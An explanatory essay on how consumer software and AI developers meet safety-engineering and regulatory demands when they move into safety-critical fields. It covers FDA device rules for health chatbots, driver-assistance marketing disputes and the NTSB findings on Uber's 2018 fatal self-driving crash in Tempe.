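# Safety practice when AI developers move from low-stakes products into safety-critical domains

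## How consumer software and safety-critical industries differ

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, injury or serious damage, such as an aircraft's flight controls, a pacemaker or a nuclear reactor's cooling system. The industries that build these systems have spent decades working out how to make them safe and convince outsiders that they are. Consumer software developed separately. Faults in products such as photo apps rarely hurt anyone, so their makers faced few safety rules and formed habits that favour speed.

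Consumer software and safety-critical industries have overlapped since about 2009, as software companies, and manufacturers that work in a similar way, have put products into cars, hospitals and critical computer networks. In 2025 and 2026, large technology companies and AI developers began offering health assistants to the public. A company that moves into a safety-critical industry has to produce assurance, which few consumer software teams have had to do. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

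### Consumer software practice

For example, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta, the owner of Facebook, frequently pushes new code to users. A colleague normally reviews each change, and automated tests run on it. The company then does a staged rollout, releasing the change to a small share of users or machines and widening the release only if nothing goes wrong. Engineers watch the logs and undo the change if they see trouble.

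The number of changes per Meta developer rose 51 percent within a year, mostly because of AI coding agents, and human reviewers fell behind. Meta now lets an automated system review low-risk changes, and that system has merged more than 331,000 of them. It relies partly on a risk score. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the score flags 10 percent of all changes, including 60 percent of those that would cause an incident. Other checks, and the ability to reverse a change quickly, have to deal with the remaining 40 percent.

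Software companies also experiment on live users. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns some users to a new version and others to the old one, and compares the groups. For *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026), Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues gathered 26 experts, most from large online platforms, to record how the industry does this. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, typically lasting from three days to three months. Slides by two Meta engineers, Lees and Martin Montull (2025), describe thousands of simultaneous experiments in advertising alone. Experiments are attractive because, as the Facebook paper *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) points out, an internet company can cheaply build and distribute many variations of a service and observe a large random sample of real users.

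AI developers have adopted live testing. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a conversational AI system whose developers run a live test of every model update. They measure the results over one week and judge success by how many users engage and how much.

These measures are averages, and they usually work well for commercial decisions. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95 percent of the time. But they also cite a Facebook experiment that switched off several quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. That group was more active than other users after a month but less active after two years. Rare harms are even harder to detect. If a change would kill one user in a million, a test on 100,000 people would have about a 90 percent chance of showing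 no deaths, and a single death would not noticeably change average engagement.

Makers of consumer software fix many bugs after launch, and their licences commonly supply the program "as is" and limit the maker's liability if it fails. This is reasonable when errors do little harm and can be reversed, because finding them all before launch would cost more than the errors themselves. If a feed shows the wrong post, for example, the user scrolls on and an engineer restores the old version.

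The same reasoning fails once software controls something that can hurt people. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety since the mid-1990s, gave an example in a 2025 interview for Embedded's *Just Turn Off All the Computers*. Some rental scooters braked suddenly and injured their riders. Koopman did not remember the exact cause, but he offered a hypothetical one in which billing software locks the brake when a payment fails, without checking whether the scooter is moving. Such code could have no bugs and pass every test if nobody had written down the requirement that the scooter must not stop hard at speed.

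### Safety-critical practice

Safety engineers try to find that missing requirement before they build anything. They begin with hazards, meaning states of the system that can lead to harm under certain conditions in its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide the traditional process into eight steps, and an autopilot shows how they fit together:

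1. Engineers describe the environment: the aircraft, the weather, the crew, the sensors and the ways those sensors fail.
2. They state what the system must do, such as hold an altitude.
3. They search for hazards, for example the nose pitching down without a command.
4. They write safety requirements, among them that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. They check that these requirements deal with every hazard, and repeat the earlier steps when new hazards appear.
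6. They specify how the system will work.
7. They build it and verify that it meets the safety requirements.
8. They assemble the evidence into an argument on which someone else can base a decision.

The accident record explains why so much of this work comes before any code. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure at step 7, and the accidents trace back to step 5 and the steps that feed it. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the engineers had not addressed the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Testing software against its specification cannot reveal a hazard that the specification omits.

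Evidence gathered in one setting proves little about another, so makers limit a system's use to an operating domain, the conditions for which they have designed and tested it. For a robotaxi, that might be mapped city streets in dry weather. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and judges software only as part of a particular aircraft. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), George Pappas, who chaired a US National Academies committee on the subject, said that safety engineers restrict the domain to reach a certain level of safety, while machine-learning researchers aim for a model that works everywhere. Thomas Dietterich, another committee member, added that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average accuracy and safety engineers at the worst case.

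Independent review guards against the builders' optimism. Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance work. Safety-critical industries require more independence between builders and checkers as the stakes rise.

Safety-critical industries control changes to a system because the evidence that it is safe applies to only one version. Even a safety improvement can add a hazard. For example, a fire-suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay can itself fail. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which engineers freeze after certification, with AI systems that developers keep retraining and connecting to new tools. Aircraft makers do still update certified software, but each update needs new evidence.

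Accident reporting is mandatory because serious accidents are rare, and a company that waits for its own accidents will learn too late. Reports help only if someone is required to act on them. In 1972 a cargo door blew open on a DC-10 airliner, and the cabin floor partly collapsed, damaging controls beneath it. The crew landed safely. Investigators identified the fault, but the FAA left the repair to an informal agreement with the manufacturer, and in 1974 the same failure killed 346 people near Paris.

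These methods are slow and expensive, but they have made commercial flight very safe. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the study that Pappas chaired, puts the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. Pappas contrasts the 95 or 97 percent accuracy that may satisfy machine-learning researchers with the one-in-a-billion error rate that safety engineers want. The comparison is rough, since accuracy is measured per image or answer and aviation targets usually count failures per hour, but the gap is still enormous. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that trying harder with everyday methods will not close it.

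### How regulators check

Regulators differ in when they look at the evidence. Under self-certification, the maker declares that a product meets the rules, and the regulator checks afterwards, if at all. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall later. Under premarket review, a regulator examines the evidence before the product may be sold, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with implantable pacemakers. Postmarket monitoring tracks a product's performance and harms once it is in use, as when a pump maker counts failures in hospitals.

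The rules that apply to a product depend largely on its intended use, meaning what the maker says or implies it is for. A wristband sold for counting steps is a gadget, but it may become a medical device if the maker sells it for detecting an irregular heartbeat.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. For a driverless shuttle on a hospital campus, the main claim might be that the shuttle poses no more risk to pedestrians than a careful human driver. Supporting claims, each with test results, would cover its top speed, brakes and ability to detect people at night. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They stress that a safety case should accompany a system from early development until its retirement.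 Done badly, it becomes "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made. Specialists still dispute how well the method suits AI models.

### Who entered which field

Google was an early entrant into safety-critical domains. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, its chief safety officer told a US Senate committee (Peña, 2026). The most recent entrants are the makers of the five consumer health assistants that Athni (2026) compares in *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants*.

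| When | Company | Step into a safety-critical field |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Google (later Waymo) | Starts developing self-driving cars |
| 2013 | CrowdStrike | Launches security software that hospitals and airlines later depend on |
| 2015 | Tesla | Activates Autopilot driver assistance in customers' cars |
| 2016 | Uber | Carries passengers in self-driving test cars in Pittsburgh |
| By 2018 | Epic | Supplies hospitals with automated sepsis warnings |
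| 2018 | Apple | Adds an electrocardiogram app to its watch |
| 2018 | Google | Tries AI screening for diabetic eye disease in Thai clinics |
| 2022 | Cruise (General Motors) | Opens driverless taxi rides to the public in San Francisco |
| 2024 | Xiaomi | Sells its first car, with driver assistance |
| October 2025 | Verily (Alphabet) | Launches Verily Me |
| January 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon | Introduce ChatGPT Health, Claude for Healthcare and One Medical's Health AI |
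| March 2026 | Microsoft | Introduces Copilot Health |

The health assistants use people's medical records, and most can explain laboratory results. They differ in how directly clinicians are involved. Verily has licensed providers review users' records, and Amazon's assistant can refer a user to a One Medical clinician. ChatGPT Health mainly answers questions and tracks health data, and OpenAI says it is not meant for diagnosis or treatment.

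### What general-purpose models change

A general-purpose model is an AI model built for many tasks, on which others build products for particular uses. An autopilot receives a known set of sensor readings, while a chatbot receives whatever a person types. The National Academies committee notes that the breadth of general-purpose models makes their range of operating conditions hard to define. Rewording a question can also change the model's answer, so testing one wording provides little evidence about how the model will respond to another.

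An AI system's behaviour also depends on what surrounds the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* lists the instructions a developer writes, the documents the system retrieves and the tools it can use. Thousands of products may use the same model with different instructions, documents and tools, and the model's maker may know nothing about most of these products.

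Bloomfield and Rushby see two problems with applying the eight-step process to learned models. A model's developer can hardly carry out steps 1 to 5 without knowing the environment, so that work falls to whoever builds the application. Steps 6 and 7 are difficult for everyone, because nobody understands in detail how a learned model produces a particular output. They propose that model developers work through representative applications and surround the model with simpler, well-understood components that check what it does.

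OpenAI and Anthropic can less easily claim not to know how their health assistants will be used, because they chose that use themselves and built the products on their own models. They can therefore describe the users and look for hazards as any device maker would.

### Two views of speed

Many safety engineers consider the habit of releasing software quickly a hazard in itself. In *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, published in Scientific American, the transport engineer Steven Shladover argued that Tesla and Cruise had brought a culture of "moving fast and breaking things" to a field that needs patience. According to Shladover, Cruise had neither a chief safety officer nor an effective safety management system, which covers safety policy, risk management, checking and training. The field had already received a serious warning in 2018, when one of Uber's test cars killed a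 pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that automation moves human error in driving from the driver to the programmer rather than removing it, and that the error can stay hidden until a situation triggers it. Cummings wants regulators to set operating limits and does not trust companies to police themselves, but calls it irresponsible to demand a ban or even a pause.

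Koopman argues in *Safety Is Not Their First Priority* that no company can put safety above everything else, including its own survival. A company should meet a minimum safety standard acceptable to everyone its product affects, and may then trade further safety against other goals. Koopman objects when companies excuse falling short of that minimum by warning against letting the perfect be the enemy of the good.

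Defenders of iterative release argue that nobody can foresee every failure in advance, and that software becomes safe through use, monitoring and repair. Mykel Kochenderfer, a Stanford aeronautics professor, observes in Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* that aviation also improved incrementally, through risk-taking and repeated testing. The National Academies committee similarly notes that the Wright brothers accepted risks no airline passenger would accept today, and warns that a society that tolerates too little risk will lose innovations. Delay can also lead to deaths if the new system is safer than what people use now. Waymo makes the strongest claim of this kind, saying that its vehicles have ten times fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers over the same distance in the same conditions (Shepardson 2026, *Waymo to defend self-driving safety record, warn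 on China*).

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who submitted testimony to the same Senate hearing as Peña, rejects the inference that caution causes deaths. Smith argues that people die on the roads because society as a whole is careless about road safety. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* includes another objection, which compares driverless cars with cancer drugs: a company cannot skip the rules for drug trials on the ground that patients would die of cancer anyway. Schneier finds both sides compelling.

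The aviation example supports a particular kind of iteration, in which aircraft makers learned from use through compulsory accident reports and reviewed changes. This is very different from a one-week test scored on engagement. Waymo's figure is serious evidence for deployment, but it is an average, which can hide particular failures. When the company presented it, federal agencies were investigating a Waymo car that had struck a child near a school and others that had driven past school buses while children were getting on or off.

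## Deciding whether a product falls under safety regulation

A company entering a safety-critical field first has to find out which rules apply to its product. In US medicine, that depends on whether the product is a medical device. Device makers generally have to register with the FDA, follow its labelling and manufacturing rules, and report injuries, and many need its authorization before they can sell a device. A company whose product is not a device has none of these duties. Whether a product counts as a device depends mainly on its intended use.

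### How intended use decides

US law defines a medical device partly by its purpose, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance on software that helps with medical decisions, states that software is not a device if it analyses a person's retina to let them into a building. The software would be a device if it examined the same retina for diabetic eye disease.

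To classify a product, a company has to look at what it claims about the product, who the user is, what action the output prompts and whether any exemption applies.

The claim includes more than the official description, because FDA rules let the agency infer a maker's intent from its advertising, the product's design and the circumstances of sale. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), which covers fitness and lifestyle products, a diagnostic threshold in the user interface disqualifies a product even if its advertisements never mention disease.

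The user matters because Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, who can check the advice, but made no matching exemption for software that advises patients. According to the FDA, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

The agency also considers what the user will do with the output, and how soon. It treats a list of options for a doctor to think over more leniently than an instruction or an alarm.

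Exemptions come in two kinds. Congress has excluded some software from the definition of a device. For other products the FDA uses "enforcement discretion": the product may well be a device, but the agency does not intend to enforce the rules. The agency can reverse that decision, so a company that relies on it has less protection than one whose product Congress has excluded. One product may also combine exempt and regulated functions.

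Examples from the two guidance documents show how products concerned with food and blood sugar can end up in different places:

| Product | Treatment by the FDA | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Food tracker for managing weight | Not a device | The claim mentions no disease |
| Calorie tracker that "may help living well with" type 2 diabetes | Covered by the wellness policy | Doctors accept that healthy habits help |
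| Microneedle glucose sensor for people without diabetes | Outside the wellness policy | It pierces the skin |
| Software that gives a doctor next-step options from a patient's glucose tests | Not a device, if the doctor can check the basis | Professional user, no urgency |
| Software that reads a glucose monitor every 30 minutes and warns the doctor of low blood sugar | Device | Repeated readings, urgent decision |
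| Software that calculates a patient's insulin dose | Device | Patient user, urgent decision |

### The January 2026 guidance

The FDA revised both documents on 6 January 2026 and reissued the decision-support guidance later that month with a minor correction. Its commissioner said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) called it unusual for the agency to make changes this large without asking for public comment.

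The wellness policy covers low-risk products sold only for general wellness. Claims about sleep, stress, fitness or weight qualify. A company may also mention a chronic disease if it says only that healthy habits "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it, and if the link is medically accepted. An app can therefore track sleep and exercise to help someone live well with anxiety, but its maker cannot claim that it treats an anxiety disorder. The policy excludes implants, products that pierce the skin, and risky technologies such as lasers.

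The 2026 version of the FDA's policy can cover wearables that estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose through non-invasive sensors. The maker must not offer them as substitutes for authorised devices or use them to guide medical care, and it must validate any values that look like clinical ones. When a reading is out of range, the product may suggest seeing a health professional but must not name a disease or call the reading abnormal, so a user with dangerously high blood pressure might get only a vague hint. The FDA adds that being covered by the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

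For decision-support software, Congress set four conditions, and a product must meet all of them to escape the definition of a device:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, records and test results.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing the professional's judgement.
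4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that produced one specific recommendation as a device. The agency now says it will not enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts can qualify, but urgent uses, such as predicting an event within the next 24 hours, remain regulated. The FDA reasons that people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, especially when they have no time to check them.

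The wellness revision seems to be the larger change. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had loosened some limits on wellness tools but had not changed how it regulates AI that counts as a medical device.

### A chatbot that reads lab results

Suppose a chatbot has access to a patient's health record, and someone asks it about a potassium test. The FDA treats a single lab result in a record as medical information, not a signal, so the chatbot can meet the first two conditions.

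A chatbot that answers doctors' questions may be exempt from regulation if the doctor can review the basis for its recommendations. This condition is hard for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends telling the doctor how the developer built and validated the software, what data it relied on and which facts about the patient bear on the recommendation. The last of these is hard to supply because learned models are opaque, though a chatbot that cites the clinical guideline it is applying would come closer to doing so.

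If the patient is asking, the chatbot fails the third condition. The wellness policy usually won't cover it either, because a useful explanation of an abnormal result tends to mention a disease or a diagnostic threshold. Two other exemptions might apply. Congress excluded software that displays lab results with general background information, but not software that interprets or analyses the results. Under an older policy on medical apps, the FDA does not enforce device rules against apps that use a checklist of symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to consult a doctor.

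Whether the chatbot counts as a device therefore depends heavily on what it answers. It might explain that potassium helps nerves and muscles work, which is background information. It might also warn that this patient's level of 6.2 is high enough to disturb the heart's rhythm and that they should be seen today, or advise skipping tonight's blood pressure tablet. Under the FDA's wording, both the warning and the advice about the tablet look like device functions. A single conversation can include all three answers, and the developer wrote none of them in advance.

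After the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026, MedTech Dive reported that commercial chatbots did not fall under the agency's oversight and that it had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. The discussion paper does not settle which generative AI functions count as devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

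### The 2026 health assistants

The large companies that launched health assistants in early 2026 had to describe them with this boundary in mind. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a product that connects to a user's medical records and to apps such as Apple Health. It can explain recent test results, help prepare for an appointment, suggest diet and exercise routines and compare insurance options. OpenAI says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and supports medical care without replacing it. But OpenAI also says more than 260 physicians helped shape how it responds, including how urgently it encourages people to see a clinician. A regulator could read that as evidence that OpenAI expects people to act on the answers.

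Days later, Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare, mostly for hospitals, insurers and health companies. It invites these organisations to use Claude "for medical purposes". Subscribers in the US can also connect their own lab results and records, and Claude then summarises their history, explains test results in plain language and looks for patterns across their health data. Anthropic says that Claude is designed to include disclaimers where relevant, admit uncertainty and direct people to health professionals for personal guidance, but it does not say in the announcement that the product is not for diagnosis or treatment.

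Microsoft's Copilot Health followed in March. *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) explains that the product draws on records from more than 50,000 US hospitals and other providers and on data from more than 50 kinds of wearable. The announcement has a section headed "Towards Medical Superintelligence", and ends by saying that the product is not intended to "diagnose, treat, or prevent diseases". Microsoft's help page, *About Copilot Health*, invites users to ask what their symptoms might mean and what kind of care to look for. The page also calls Copilot Health a "direct-to-consumer wellness product" to explain why the US health privacy law does not apply. However, a product that discusses what symptoms mean would be hard to fit into the FDA's definition of wellness.

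Amazon first offered Health AI to members of One Medical, its chain of clinics, and in March began opening it to other US customers. The assistant explains lab results and symptoms, helps with prescription renewals and connects users to One Medical clinicians. Amazon states that the product is not for diagnosis or treatment "without the support of a care provider". Its suggested questions for the assistant include which allergy medicines are safe with the user's current prescriptions. The FDA lists software that checks drug interactions for a doctor as an example of an exempt function, but the exemption does not apply when a patient asks.

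### Arguments over the disclaimer

One reason to accept the companies' line is that people already ask chatbots about their health. OpenAI says more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, and Microsoft's consumer products answer more than 50 million health questions a day. These people will ask anyway, and a model with access to their records should give more relevant answers. Books and websites have long explained lab results without FDA review, and a patient who reads an explanation still needs a clinician to prescribe a drug or operate. Physicians cited in The Next Web's *Microsoft launches Copilot Health* accepted that such tools could help people get information as care becomes more expensive and clinicians are stretched. An opinion article in Reason (2025) argues that costly regulation of mental health chatbots would harm people looking for simple help.

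Critics reply that these products give medical advice, whatever the companies call it. Futurism described OpenAI's caveat as "ludicrously self-defeating" for a product that reads medical records. Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data?* reported that OpenAI's marketing material showed users asking for ways to relieve symptoms. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. The terms of Congress's exemption for professional software also count against the companies, since most patients cannot check a recommendation as a doctor can. A clinician also cannot protect someone who stays at home because a chatbot wrongly reassured them.

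People already ask these questions, which is a good reason to improve the answers but not to treat all of them as mere information. Explaining what a test measures is close to what a textbook does, but using a person's records to tell them whether to seek care tonight is much closer to what a triage nurse does. A disclaimer probably changes little about what that person does next. But reviewing everything a general chatbot might say would be very hard, and could take help away from people who have no good alternative. Reviewing only the functions that interpret results or advise on urgency would be more practical.

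### Companies that reached the line earlier

Apple divided a product in this way in 2018. It submitted two heart functions of its watch to the FDA, an electrocardiogram app and a feature that notifies users of an irregular rhythm. The agency authorised each as a separate piece of medical software, through a route for new kinds of low- to moderate-risk device. Among other limits, the electrocardiogram app was not for people under 22, and the notifications were not for people already diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder. The watch itself remained a consumer product, and Apple could keep changing the watch's other functions without FDA review. Chatbot developers would find this split harder because one model produces every answer, but they could route questions about lab results to a separate component and have that reviewed.

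23andMe sold a $99 saliva test with reports on more than 250 diseases and conditions, and presented the results as information for customers. In November 2013 the FDA sent the company a warning letter telling it to stop marketing the test. The agency based its argument on what customers might do with the results. A woman with a false positive for a BRCA mutation, which raises the risk of breast cancer, might have unnecessary surgery, and a patient who read a report on drug response might change a dose without medical advice. The FDA also complained that 23andMe had begun a television campaign after months without contacting the agency. Within weeks, the company stopped offering health reports to new customers. The FDA later authorised it to sell a single carrier test, in 2015, and reports on the risk of ten diseases, in 2017, which consumers could get without a doctor.

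In 2025 Whoop, which makes a fitness band, introduced a feature that estimates blood pressure and described it as a wellness function. The FDA sent a warning letter in July, arguing that this label did not change the feature's purpose because blood pressure is so closely tied to diagnosing hypertension. Whoop disagreed and kept the feature. Six months later the FDA included a very similar product as an example in its wellness guidance, a wrist-worn device that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure to assess activity and recovery. The agency now accepts such a product if the maker has validated the blood pressure values and implies no medical use. Whoop's position largely prevailed, but another company that kept a feature despite a warning letter would be relying on a similar change of policy.

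### The same boundary in cars

Driver assistance systems may steer and brake, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. In California, a company needs a state permit to test or operate cars that drive themselves, but not to sell driver assistance. As with a health chatbot, what a company tells people about the product affects both which rules apply and how people use it.

The start-up comma.ai planned to sell a $999 kit that added automatic steering and speed control to certain Honda and Acura cars. In October 2016 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, wrote to ask how the kit worked and how the company had tested it, and threatened fines if comma.ai did not answer. It also urged the company to delay sales until it was sure the kit was safe. comma.ai had said that the driver would remain responsible, but NHTSA considered that insufficient because some drivers would probably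 use the kit beyond its stated purpose. The next day the founder, George Hotz, wrote "It isn't worth it" on Twitter and cancelled the product.

NHTSA had asked questions without banning anything, so a company with good test records could have answered. The technology still reached the road after the cancellation, because comma.ai released its driving software for free about a month later and afterwards sold hardware on which car owners could install it themselves.

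In July 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading customers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to a statement on Tesla's website that the system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla did tell drivers to supervise the car, but the DMV argued that these warnings contradicted the advertising and did not stop it from being misleading.

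An administrative judge largely agreed, and recommended suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV adopted the findings in December 2025, but set aside the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before any suspension of sales. Tesla had already renamed its more advanced system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. Tesla sued that month to overturn the finding of false advertising. Tesla continued to sell cars throughout the three and a half years it took for the case to bring about the name change.

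### Questions to answer in writing

Before launch, a company should write down its answers to the following questions, and a reviewer should ask to see them:

1. What is the product for, in one sentence, and do the advertisements, interface and suggested questions agree with it?
2. Who will use it, and could that person recognise a wrong answer?
3. What is the most serious thing a user might do, or fail to do, because of an output, and how quickly?
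4. Which exemption covers each function, and does it come from a statute or from enforcement discretion?
5. What will the company do if the regulator withdraws that discretion?
6. What do early users ask the product to do, and how much of that lies outside the stated purpose?
7. Apart from the disclaimer, what in the product prevents dangerous uses outside that purpose?
8. Which new features, claims or groups of users would require the company to answer these questions again, and who decides?

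## Identifying hazards before testing in public

Once a company knows which rules apply to its product, it should work out how the product could hurt someone. This has to happen before testing in public, because a test on a public road exposes people who never agreed to take part. Uber did too little of this work before sending self-driving test cars onto the streets of Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road.

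The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates the causes of transport accidents and recommends changes, but cannot order them. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses recorded data to reconstruct the car's last seconds before the crash and examines how Uber had prepared for the tests.

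### The crash in Tempe

Uber's self-driving unit had fitted a Volvo XC90 with radar, cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and its own driving software. The car drove itself only on routes Uber had mapped in advance, and an operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Just before 10 pm, the car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour, the speed limit, on a dry road with street lights. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

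The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual behaviour of its class. For example, it expected a vehicle to keep following its lane. But the software discarded the earlier positions whenever an object's class changed, and it treated anything in the "other" class as stationary.

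The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
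| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane | Identifies an emergency and holds off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

Herzberg was walking towards the car's lane the whole time, which a few successive positions would have shown. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and had to start its prediction again.

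The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and even the correct classification might not have been enough for it to predict that she would cross the road. Uber's design did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were outside a crosswalk. The software could predict that they would cross only if it kept recognising them as pedestrians and tracked their movement.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. In such cases, Uber had programmed the car to hold off braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. However, the car did not alert the operator when that second began. When it ended, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the crash altogether,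 not merely to reduce the speed of impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, having slowed a little for a planned right turn.

The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber had set this to switch off whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to choose between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The factory system prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which favours its product, but a British research centre that restaged the crash with a dummy also found that the factory system either avoided the collision or slowed the car substantially.

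Uber originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record the software's mistakes. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to a single operator, because a new tablet had made recording easier and the change let the company run more cars. The operator that night was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about one second before impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

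### What Uber had not done

The car logged no sensor or system failure during the trip, and the software behaved as Uber had designed it. The NTSB therefore looked closely at how the company managed risk. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of road tests. The head of operations was responsible for this along with other duties, but had no experience in safety management. The unit also had no formal safety plan to set out who should assess which risks.

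A proper risk assessment could have caught a flaw in how Uber's software handled pedestrians. Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, partly to prepare them for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such people. The trainers therefore knew about a hazard that the software's design did not account for. A single list of hazards, shared by trainers and engineers, would probably have exposed this omission. It should also have prompted someone to ask what the car would do if the software kept reclassifying an object, since engineers expect classification errors in a system under development.

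The one-second delay had a technical justification, and the NTSB accepted that it might be reasonable in a developmental system. But it was safe only if something else could stop the car during that second. Uber relied on the operator to do that without adequately assessing how likely an operator was to be looking away.

A formal safety plan could have required someone to approve the removal of any safeguard and to replace its function. Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it. After the crash, Uber's engineers worked with Volvo to solve the two problems that had led Uber to switch it off. They moved Uber's radars to another frequency and set rules for which system's braking commands took priority.

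Uber described its move from two operators per test vehicle to one as an operational decision. A safety division could have objected that the second operator also watched the road and helped keep the first attentive. The operator was already the last safeguard, because Uber had disabled the car's factory automatic braking, delayed its own system's emergency braking, and designed that system not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

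Uber could not have relied on earlier incidents to reveal the danger. Its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode since September 2016, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the test car. Uber's cars had struck something only twice, a bent post and a parked car. The fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times.

### The NTSB's findings and what followed

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because they were distracted by a phone. It found that Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, in which people pay less attention when supervising a system that is usually right. It traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross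 there while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote separately that the crash was "predictable and avoidable".

The board recommended that:

- Uber finish setting up a safety management system
- NHTSA require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing automated vehicles on public roads, and evaluate whether the safeguards are appropriate
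- Arizona require an application that explains how the developer will manage crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts review it before granting a permit
- the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state officials, encourage other states to do the same.

Uber made the most changes. It stopped road tests the day after the crash and resumed them nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 miles per hour. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked without the delay, even when braking could only soften a crash. Uber left Volvo's emergency braking on. It put two people in each car again and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also created a safety department independent of the development team. When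 Uber simulated the crash with its newer software, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

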